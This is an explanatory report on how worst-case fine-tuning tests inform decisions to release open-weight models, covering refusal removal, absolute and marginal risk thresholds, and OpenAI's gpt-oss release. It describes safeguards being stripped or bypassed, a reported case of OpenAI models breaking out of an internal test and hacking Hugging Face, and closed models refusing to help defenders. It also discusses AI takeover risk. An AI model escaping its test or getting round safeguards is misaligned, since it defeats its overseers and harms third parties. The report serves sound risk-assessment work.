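# How worst-case fine-tuning tests shape decisions to release open-weight AI models

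## What is decided when a developer releases model weights?

An AI language model consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights gradually, and they contain whatever the model has learned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, where customers can send requests to the models but cannot download the weights. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

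Before releasing a model's weights, some developers train a copy as a malicious user might and measure how dangerous it becomes. This is called a worst-case fine-tuning test. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI ran such a test on its gpt-oss models in 2025 and calls it malicious fine-tuning. A developer must then use the test scores to decide whether to release the weights, which it cannot take back once they are public.

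### What publication hands over

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate or study the work. Most of the well-known "open" models don't meet this standard. The missing parts matter much less for misuse, because the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. They also doubt that licences restrain people much. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

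Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model unmonitored on private machines, paying only for the computing. They can fine-tune it to handle a hospital's paperwork or for harmful purposes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that can impair a model's safety, such as removing some of the weights or merging two models. The downloader can then upload the altered copy for others to use. Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

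A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions two steps a developer can still take after a bad release. The developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and publish a safer replacement so that people lose interest in the old model, but neither step removes the copies people already have.

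### Why the usual protections drop out

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious patterns, and ban accounts. These service-layer guardrails depend on control over access, so they do not apply to downloaded copies of the model. A developer can publish filter software with the weights, and AISI sees some value in that against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run the filter.

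Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves and so stays with a released model, but it is easy to undo. AISI reports that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to reverse current methods, including ones designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues report slightly better results for the best tamper-resistant models, which withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent teams attack them. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

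People can often bypass an open-weight model's safeguards without altering its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in 2026 tests, and that the testers got past these refusals by asking again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. They published through Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains from the comparison, but their result is consistent with what AISI saw in other open-weight models.

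Developers can partly protect an open-weight model against misuse by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it during training. Working with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, AISI found that removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues note that a model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if a user supplies the relevant textbook.

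A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to judge what a misuser could turn the model into, and cannot rely much on how well it behaves at release.

### Three tests of one model

The easiest test to run uses the model as shipped, with its refusals intact. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on gpt-oss, that earlier open-weight releases from Google and Meta estimated possible harms this way, by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This test shows how the model will respond to ordinary users who don't modify it. That is close to what a decision-maker needs to know about a closed service, but it can be badly misleading for open weights. The shipped gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them, so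 the score reveals very little about what the model knows.

To measure a model's existing knowledge, testers train a copy to comply with harmful requests, without adding any training in a dangerous field. This copy is called a refusal-removed or helpful-only model. Wallace and colleagues made one with a short extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general science questions. Testing such a copy shows what a misuser with modest skill could get from the released weights, as could one with no skill who downloads somebody else's "uncensored" copy. If the copy is dangerous, the developer should assume that the published model will soon be dangerous too.

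A full worst-case fine-tuning test goes further and trains the model in the dangerous field itself, using specialist material and tools such as a web browser. The testers have to decide what kind of adversary to imitate. Wallace and colleagues imagined one with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The test gives the decision-maker an estimate of the most harm a capable and well-funded misuser could cause with the released model.

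The quality of the estimate depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. A high score shows that the model has the capability, but a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers ran out of data, time or ideas. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and fairly simple tools among the limitations of their own work. Most of their evaluations were also harmless stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, so the scores are only indirect evidence about real attacks.

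A large gap in scores between the shipped model and the refusal-removed variant means that most of the apparent safety comes from refusals, which will not last. A large gap between the refusal-removed variant and the specially trained model means that the danger depends on someone investing substantial money and expertise. Few people have both, but any one of them could make the dangerous model available to everyone else by uploading it.

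### The choices, and who makes them

Suppose the results are in. The developer has roughly five options:

- Release the weights as planned.
- Release a changed model, for example one retrained on filtered data.
- Stage the release, widening access step by step. Z.ai began this way with GLM-5.3, which at first went only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
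- Postpone, whether to finish testing or to give defenders time.
- Keep the weights closed, and perhaps sell access to the model as a service.

Only the first two of these options are final. A developer that stages or postpones a release, or keeps its weights closed, can still publish them later. Because the tests are noisy, being able to publish later is a reason to lean towards waiting when the results are unclear.

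AISI's hacking tests give some idea of how much delaying a release can help. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models of 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Even a month's delay would add substantially to that time, but only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, which a single company cannot ensure.

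The company decides whether to release the weights, but outsiders usually cannot easily tell who within the company makes that decision. Wallace and colleagues leave the judgment of how risky the release is to what they call a "holistic process", which considers threat models, available safeguards and other factors alongside their test results. They do not name a person or committee that made the final decision. Two companies with the same test results can therefore make quite different decisions. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in mid-2025 for when to publish weights, so one company could openly release a model with minimal evaluation even if another would have considered it too dangerous to release that way.

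### What stands on the other side

Deciding whether to release model weights is difficult because release has benefits as well as risks, and some of the benefits come from the same features that create the risks.

Privacy is the most straightforward benefit of open weights. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. AISI adds that the model is a dependable base to build on, because no provider can alter or discontinue it, so honest users also benefit from the fact that a release is irreversible. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use, for attackers as well as honest users. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the price per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices.

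Open weights also spread power more widely. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, concluded in a 2024 report that they bring less wealthy actors into AI research and reduce a few large developers' control of the market. Open weights help safety research too. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers study a model near the frontier, and some of AISI's work on model transparency needs access to weights. In the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the main worry is that extremely powerful future systems will escape human control. The essay argues that open-weight models can reduce that danger by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. On this view, even when a model could help people build weapons, these benefits have to be weighed against the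 deaths that misuse might cause.

Releasing weights can also help defenders against cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports Hugging Face's account that it detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to assist. Nvidia and dozens of other companies cited the episode as proof that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face has long campaigned for open AI, so it is not a neutral source, but it describes a real problem, which is that closed models that refuse most questions about hacking also refuse people who are being hacked. Publishing weights may not be the only solution. Anthropic gave vetted defenders access to its closed Mythos Preview model, and they found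 more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that arrangement doesn't help victims the company hasn't vetted.

These benefits come largely from having some capable open-weight model in the world, and there are many already. A developer should therefore weigh how much its own release would add. If similar models are already available, the added benefit may be about as small as the added risk.

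### Informing a decision or accompanying it

A test can appear alongside a release without having influenced it, most clearly when the test is completed after the weights are published. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment on 8 July, too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish. The assessment may well still be useful to companies deciding whether to adopt the model, and to the next developer who needs a comparison.

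To inform a release decision, a test has to do more than finish in time. It has to examine the model as a misuser could alter it, because results for the shipped version don't show what an altered version could do. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published fine-tuning tests of this kind that were run before release. The results also have to reach the people making the decision while they can still change it, and there has to be some possible result that would lead them to do so.

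This last condition is the hard one to check. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But the findings were favourable, so OpenAI would also have released the model if it had made the decision months before. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need a limit that the company had written down in advance, or a launch date that changed because of a bad result.

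## How does a fine-tuning result become a yes or a no?

A worst-case fine-tuning test gives the developer scores, such as the share of laboratory-troubleshooting questions that the altered model answers correctly. A score of 48% means little by itself, so most release decisions depend on two comparisons: with a fixed level of capability that the developer considers too dangerous to release, and with the models people can already get. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk and "marginal risk" for the difference from some baseline, so the first comparison can be called the absolute test and the second the marginal test.

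### The two tests

Put every quantity on the same scale, for instance the percentage of questions a model gets right. A model passes the absolute test if

S + A < T

and it passes the marginal test if

S − R ≤ M

where

- S is the candidate model's score after worst-case fine-tuning;
- A is an allowance for missed elicitation, meaning the extra points that a misuser with more time, better data or better tools might get out of the model;
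- T is the capability threshold, which the developer fixes before testing;
- R is the score of the best reference model;
- M is the largest increase over the reference model that the developer will tolerate.

"Marginal" risk here means additional risk, which can be large or small. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, whose writers had proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, explained this to a reader who thought they were calling the risk low.

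The decision depends heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance, the technology of some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For an open-weight release, the best open-weight model already available is probably the easiest baseline to defend. A closed model may be stronger, but its users face the provider's filters, and the provider can withdraw it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, give this difference between open and closed models as a reason not to judge a release only against other available models.

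The marginal test omits the allowance A because it cancels out if the testers missed about as much on both models. That requires them to try equally hard on both, which takes a lot of work. OpenAI used both tests on gpt-oss but fine-tuned only its own model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the rival models could do at worst. This made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, so the mistake was on the cautious side. But if hobbyists have spent a year getting the most out of the reference model, and the testers have spent two weeks on the candidate, the candidate will look like a smaller step than it is.

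### How large should the allowance be?

A is the hardest of these numbers to defend because it is an allowance for whatever the testers didn't find. Testers can estimate it by trying more methods and measuring how much each adds. Wallace and colleagues tried several extra techniques on hacking tasks, and none improved the score by more than four percentage points. That is decent evidence for a small allowance, at least against attackers using 2025 methods.

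But people will still have the weights years later, when computing is cheaper and the tools are better. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving room for this when setting thresholds. They also cite research in which a group of open models working together did better on various tasks than single fine-tuned ones, which a test of one model alone would miss. Users can often improve reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, just by paying for more computing when they run them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' written policies. The review gave one developer 10% for its treatment of later improvements, because its policy only implied that they would lead to a new assessment.

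A developer can also build the caution into the threshold, T, by lowering it. Raman and colleagues suggest that if a company would set the threshold for a closed model at the level of human experts, the threshold for open weights might be halfway to that level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also calls for lower thresholds for open weights. It was produced by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. Lowering T by ten points has the same effect on the verdict as raising A by ten, but it is better to state the two separately so that outsiders can see whether the developer is worried about weak testing or weak safeguards.

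### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer has a test of 600 questions about why biology experiments fail. Before running it, the developer sets the threshold T at 60%, the allowance A at 6 points and the tolerated increase M at 5 points.

The model as shipped scores 5% because it refuses most of the questions. The refusal-removed variant scores 41%, and after fine-tuning on specialist material the model scores 48%. The best open-weight reference model scores 45% after the same treatment. With 600 questions, each of the last two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, because a different choice of questions could have given a different score.

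The model passes the absolute test because 48 + 6 = 54, which is below 60. It would still pass if the true score were at the top of its error bar, which would bring the total to 58.

For the marginal test, 48 − 45 = 3, which is below the limit of 5, so the model seems to pass this too. But both scores are noisy, and the error bar on their difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The true increase could be anywhere from −2.7 to 8.7 points. To be confident that it was below 5, the developer would need to shrink the error bar to 2 points, which takes eight times as many questions, or 4,800. (Comparing the models question by question would help somewhat, since they probably find many of the same questions hard.)

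Whether the developer releases the model depends on how it worded the rule. If the rule is "release unless the model is significantly better than the reference", the model passes, and it would pass even more easily on a smaller, sloppier test. If the rule is "release only if we can show that the increase is below 5 points", the model fails until the developer does more work. Only the second rule rewards careful testing, so I expect a serious policy to use it.

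### When the two tests disagree

In another example, the limits are the same but rivals have released higher-scoring models. The best open-weight reference model now scores 62% and the candidate scores 63%. The increase is one point, so the developer can publish under the marginal rule. Under the absolute rule it can't, because 63 + 6 = 69, well above 60. It has to retrain the model on filtered data, stage the release or keep the weights closed, no matter how many similar models are already on Hugging Face.

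The two rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the candidate scores 48% and the best reference model 30%, the candidate is well below the threshold but 18 points ahead of anything else available. The developer can publish under the absolute rule, but under the marginal rule it has to hold back a model that it doesn't consider dangerous, which seems excessive. A large lead is still a good reason to examine the model more closely, since nobody has seen what people do with an open model of that strength. Tse and colleagues use the comparison this way, reserving the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones and asking for much less from models well behind.

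A developer that uses both tests therefore has to say how it combines them. If a model must pass both, the developer can't release one that crosses the threshold, even if rivals already have. If passing either is enough, the threshold no longer constrains the developer once a competitor has released a model that crosses it.

### From a score to harm

Both inequalities compare test scores, but the developer is trying to prevent deaths and damage. Other industries state the acceptable risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, so someone has to argue separately that a score of 60% corresponds to an unacceptable amount of harm.

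*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to make the argument. The analysts take a specific scenario and estimate its risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice. They then estimate the risk when the attackers have a model. In a much simplified form:

added deaths per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here N is the number of attempts each year, p₀ and p₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the model, and D is the number of deaths per successful attempt. With invented figures of 20 attempts, a chance that rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and 10,000 deaths, the model adds 400 deaths a year. With 2 attempts, it adds 40. The fine-tuning test helps estimate only p₁, so two developers with identical scores could produce harm estimates that differ tenfold, and further fine-tuning would not resolve the difference.

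N may be small. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people who could carry one out evidently don't want to. A model that mainly helps experts may therefore add little risk, while one that gives violent people an ability they currently lack could add a lot.

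Tse and colleagues argue that whether a capability is acceptable also depends on a society's defences, such as how well it screens DNA orders and protects its computer networks. Raman and colleagues would consider drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons than for hacking, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches.

Harmless stand-in tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. Wallace and colleagues say that a good score on their hacking exercises doesn't show that a model has reached OpenAI's threshold, but a poor score strongly suggests that it lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need. A low score can therefore directly support a release, provided the testers tried hard to raise it, while after a high score the developer needs to run slower and more expensive tests with human experts.

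### Uncertainty when release is final

Raman and colleagues say a developer can require either the average estimate or the top of its confidence interval to be below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, they want a larger test before anyone concludes that the model is safe.

There is a strong case for using the top of the interval for open-weight models, and perhaps for being stricter still. Suppose a company would notice and withdraw a dangerous closed model within a month, while a dangerous open-weight model would remain useful to attackers for two years, until something better replaced it. Releasing the open-weight model by mistake would then do 24 times as much harm, so to keep the expected harm equal, the developer should accept only a twenty-fourth of the chance of making that mistake.

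In the invented example, adding 4 points for error left roughly a 2.5% chance that the true score was higher. Cutting that chance to a twenty-fourth, about 0.1%, requires adding 6.3 points instead. The total becomes 48 + 6.3 + 6 = 60.3, just over the threshold, so the model would fail as an open-weight release even though it would pass as a hosted service with the same scores.

However, the error bar covers only chance variation in which questions are on the test. It doesn't cover a badly chosen threshold or an allowance that turns out to be much too small, and those errors could easily be larger. Tse and colleagues want developers to openly report the wider uncertainty of open-weight estimates and account for it when deciding whether to release a model.

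Raman and colleagues warn against treating any detectable increase in risk as intolerable, since that would penalise developers for measuring carefully. When a result is unclear, developers have options between full release and refusal. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspension. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk remains broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies.

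### Many small steps

The marginal test has a serious weakness when developers apply it repeatedly, because each release becomes the reference model for the next and R keeps rising. The table continues the invented example, with each release scoring 4 points more than the last, and omits error bars for simplicity.

| Release | Score | Increase over previous best | Marginal test (limit 5) | Score plus allowance | Absolute test (threshold 60) |
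|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 45 | | | | |
| 1 | 49 | 4 | Pass | 55 | Pass |
| 2 | 53 | 4 | Pass | 59 | Pass |
| 3 | 57 | 4 | Pass | 63 | Fail |
| 4 | 61 | 4 | Pass | 67 | Fail |
| 5 | 65 | 4 | Pass | 71 | Fail |

After five releases, the best open-weight model is 20 points above the starting reference, four times the tolerated increase, even though every developer has followed the marginal rule. If five companies take turns, with one release every two months, this takes less than a year. A single company could do the same by splitting a large improvement into several small releases.

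The essay *Marginal risk is BS* argues that if ten companies each add 1% to the total risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and at that pace it would more than triple in a year. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about open-weight releases and say developers should therefore also consider absolute risk.

A relative limit adds to the problem, because a 5% increase allows more added risk as the baseline risk grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against counting models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

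One remedy is to keep the reference fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. If R stays at 45 in the table, the second release already fails, because 53 − 45 = 8, which is more than the allowed increase M of 5. But a marginal test with a fixed reference is equivalent to an absolute test with a threshold of R + M, in this case 50, so developers still have to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

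### What does holding back prevent?

Defenders of the marginal test have a good reply. If the developer of the fourth model in the table keeps its weights closed, attackers can still use the third model, which is already on thousands of private machines and scores only four points lower. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about its model Inkling, concluding that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

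If a company withholds a model, rivals may also release similar ones soon. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises comparison with other models because the baseline keeps changing, but it reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with open-weight models of similar capability, without presenting comparable evaluations. Holding back would therefore have delayed open-weight models of that capability by a few weeks.

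A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* made the point with numbers, though about a separate danger, AI escaping human control. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two developers the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third developer adds less than 3 points to a risk that was already very high. The essay's author accepted the correction and added a footnote saying the original calculation had overstated marginal risk.

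The reply still depends on attackers being able to use the existing model just as well. Williams and colleagues examine the conditions for this in the related case of a company that weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weak. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, which they may not if the new release is from a much better-known company. They must also be able to switch to it easily. Finally, the two models together must be no more useful than either alone. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

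They also compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that precautions at that mine alone wouldn't have saved the worker, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. Similarly, each developer of open-weight models treats R as a fact about the world, though the developers together determine it. The defenders' reply is therefore a fairly strong argument about one release by a company that is behind its rivals, but a weak one about what rule all the companies, or a government, should adopt.

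### An estimate in lives

Neither test accounts for the benefits of releasing a model. Ryan Greenblatt tries to weigh them in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, posted in June 2025. The post concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or similar weapons. He estimates that open-weight models at this level would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such weights and closed models have good safeguards.

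Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives somewhat more than 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires a larger increase in that chance or some probability of even deadlier pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

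The post nevertheless concludes that release would probably do more good than harm, because open weights could also make it less likely that AI escapes human control. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. That is about 1.6 billion people, so open weights would offset a year of the estimated harm if they prevented one in 16,000 of those expected deaths. If the expected toll were instead 0.01% of humanity, they would need to prevent about one death in eight, which is much less plausible.

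Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, and describes them as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But Greenblatt advises people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them either. The conclusion would change for models that could substantially speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt also says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models.

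Commenters questioned both sides of the calculation. One noted that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year now. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that, and the commenter didn't know whether this was too low or too high. Greenblatt believes that relevant experts would give a similar estimate, but the formal models based on expert surveys were unpublished at the time, so readers couldn't check.

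Another commenter thought that the post exaggerated the benefits, because safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which become dangerous later and are cheaper to filter biological data from. The reply was that researchers already use fairly large models and would use them more as the tools improved. The commenter's objection seems to me the most damaging, because the whole case for release depends on the research and public awareness that the largest models add.

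## What part did fine-tuning tests play in the release of gpt-oss?

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, four months after announcing an open-weight model and after postponing it twice. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, and it published the findings the same day as the weights. The public record covers OpenAI's tests and conclusions fairly well, but it contains much less about what the company would have done if the results had been worse.

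### From announcement to launch

OpenAI recommended this kind of test well before it released gpt-oss. In response to NTIA's request for comments on open weights, OpenAI (2024) said that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including by fine-tuning. At the time, OpenAI had not released the weights of a general language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

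The success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 put that policy under pressure. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. On 31 March Altman announced that an open-weight reasoning model would be released in the coming months. In posts from that day, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*, he promised "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, posted that the company was studying adversarial fine-tuning in particular, and "will not release models we believe pose catastrophic risks".

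Two weeks later, on 15 April, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that would govern the release. Under the updated framework, releasing a model's weights can by itself call for a new assessment, and testers should try to match what an adversary could get out of the model, which for open weights includes fine-tuning it. OpenAI had therefore committed to a fine-tuning test before it had any gpt-oss results to report.

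OpenAI first postponed the model's release on 10 June, when Altman wrote on X that people should expect it "later this summer but not june". He said the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer. He did not mention safety in the post, which PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist* reproduces.

By 10 July the press expected a launch the following week. On 11 July Altman confirmed that this had been the plan but postponed the launch. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," Altman wrote, and said OpenAI did not know how long this would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* has the text of both postponements. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark,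 a research leader at OpenAI, praised the model but said the bar for an open release was high because "This one can't be deprecated". The launch came 25 days after Altman's announcement.

### Did a test result cause the July delay?

Neither Altman nor Clark attributed the delay to a fine-tuning result. From what Altman said in July, OpenAI might have seen a worrying early score, outside reviewers might have asked for more work, or the testing might have been behind schedule. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* mentions the July postponement shortly before describing the worst-case fine-tuning, but it includes no statement from OpenAI that one led to the other.

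Some circumstantial evidence suggests that outside reviewers were part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to criticise its fine-tuning method and to suggest only improvements that could be made within 14 business days. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the suggestions, which meant collecting more training data and building a new biology test. That work could account for the 16 business days between Altman's post of 11 July and the launch.

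However, neither organisation has published the dates of the review, which could have taken place earlier in the summer. Even if the timing is right, criticism of the test delayed the model by up to three and a half weeks. That influence was probably useful, but it is different from a developer deciding to wait because of a bad score.

### The two questions

OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The first question is a version of the absolute test, and the second is a version of the marginal test.

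"High" is a capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI has in mind harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework also has a High level for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for that, because it judged the model to be far below that threshold and thought a little extra training would not bring it much closer.

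No benchmark directly measures whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so OpenAI used its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High, as a stand-in for the threshold. If gpt-oss scored no better than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it should be below High too. For the biology comparison, OpenAI used a variant of o3 with refusals removed, so that refusals would not lower its score and make the threshold look closer than it was. This variant also gave an upper estimate of the help an attacker could already get by tricking a closed model.

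This is a sensible shortcut, but it can only show that gpt-oss was below High. If gpt-oss had scored above o3, OpenAI would have needed other evidence to decide whether it was High. The argument also depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 was below High, which in biology was probably a close call. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it beat expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. In June 2025 Heidecke said that OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July, during the second delay, OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology.

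A model roughly as capable as o3 therefore had only a limited margin below the threshold, and that margin had to cover any capabilities the testers had failed to elicit. The margin was much larger in cybersecurity, since OpenAI considered even its best released models to be well below High.

### What the scores showed

The table gives the main results for fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, taken from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch. The open-weight models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks.

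| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical biology, multiple choice | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published lab protocols | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions about creating biological threats | Above the expert baseline (20%) | Lower | Within noise of all three |
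| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four SecureBio biology tests, on average | | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | No baseline | 3 points lower | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | No baseline | Both 0% | No comparison |

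The paper and the model card cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may be why o3 ranks first on the practical biology test in the card but trails by one point in the paper.

Cybersecurity was the easy part of the decision to release gpt-oss, because when OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, its gain on the professional-level ones was within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and more hacking practice did little to fix them. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would find it hard to make them unnoticed on a live network.

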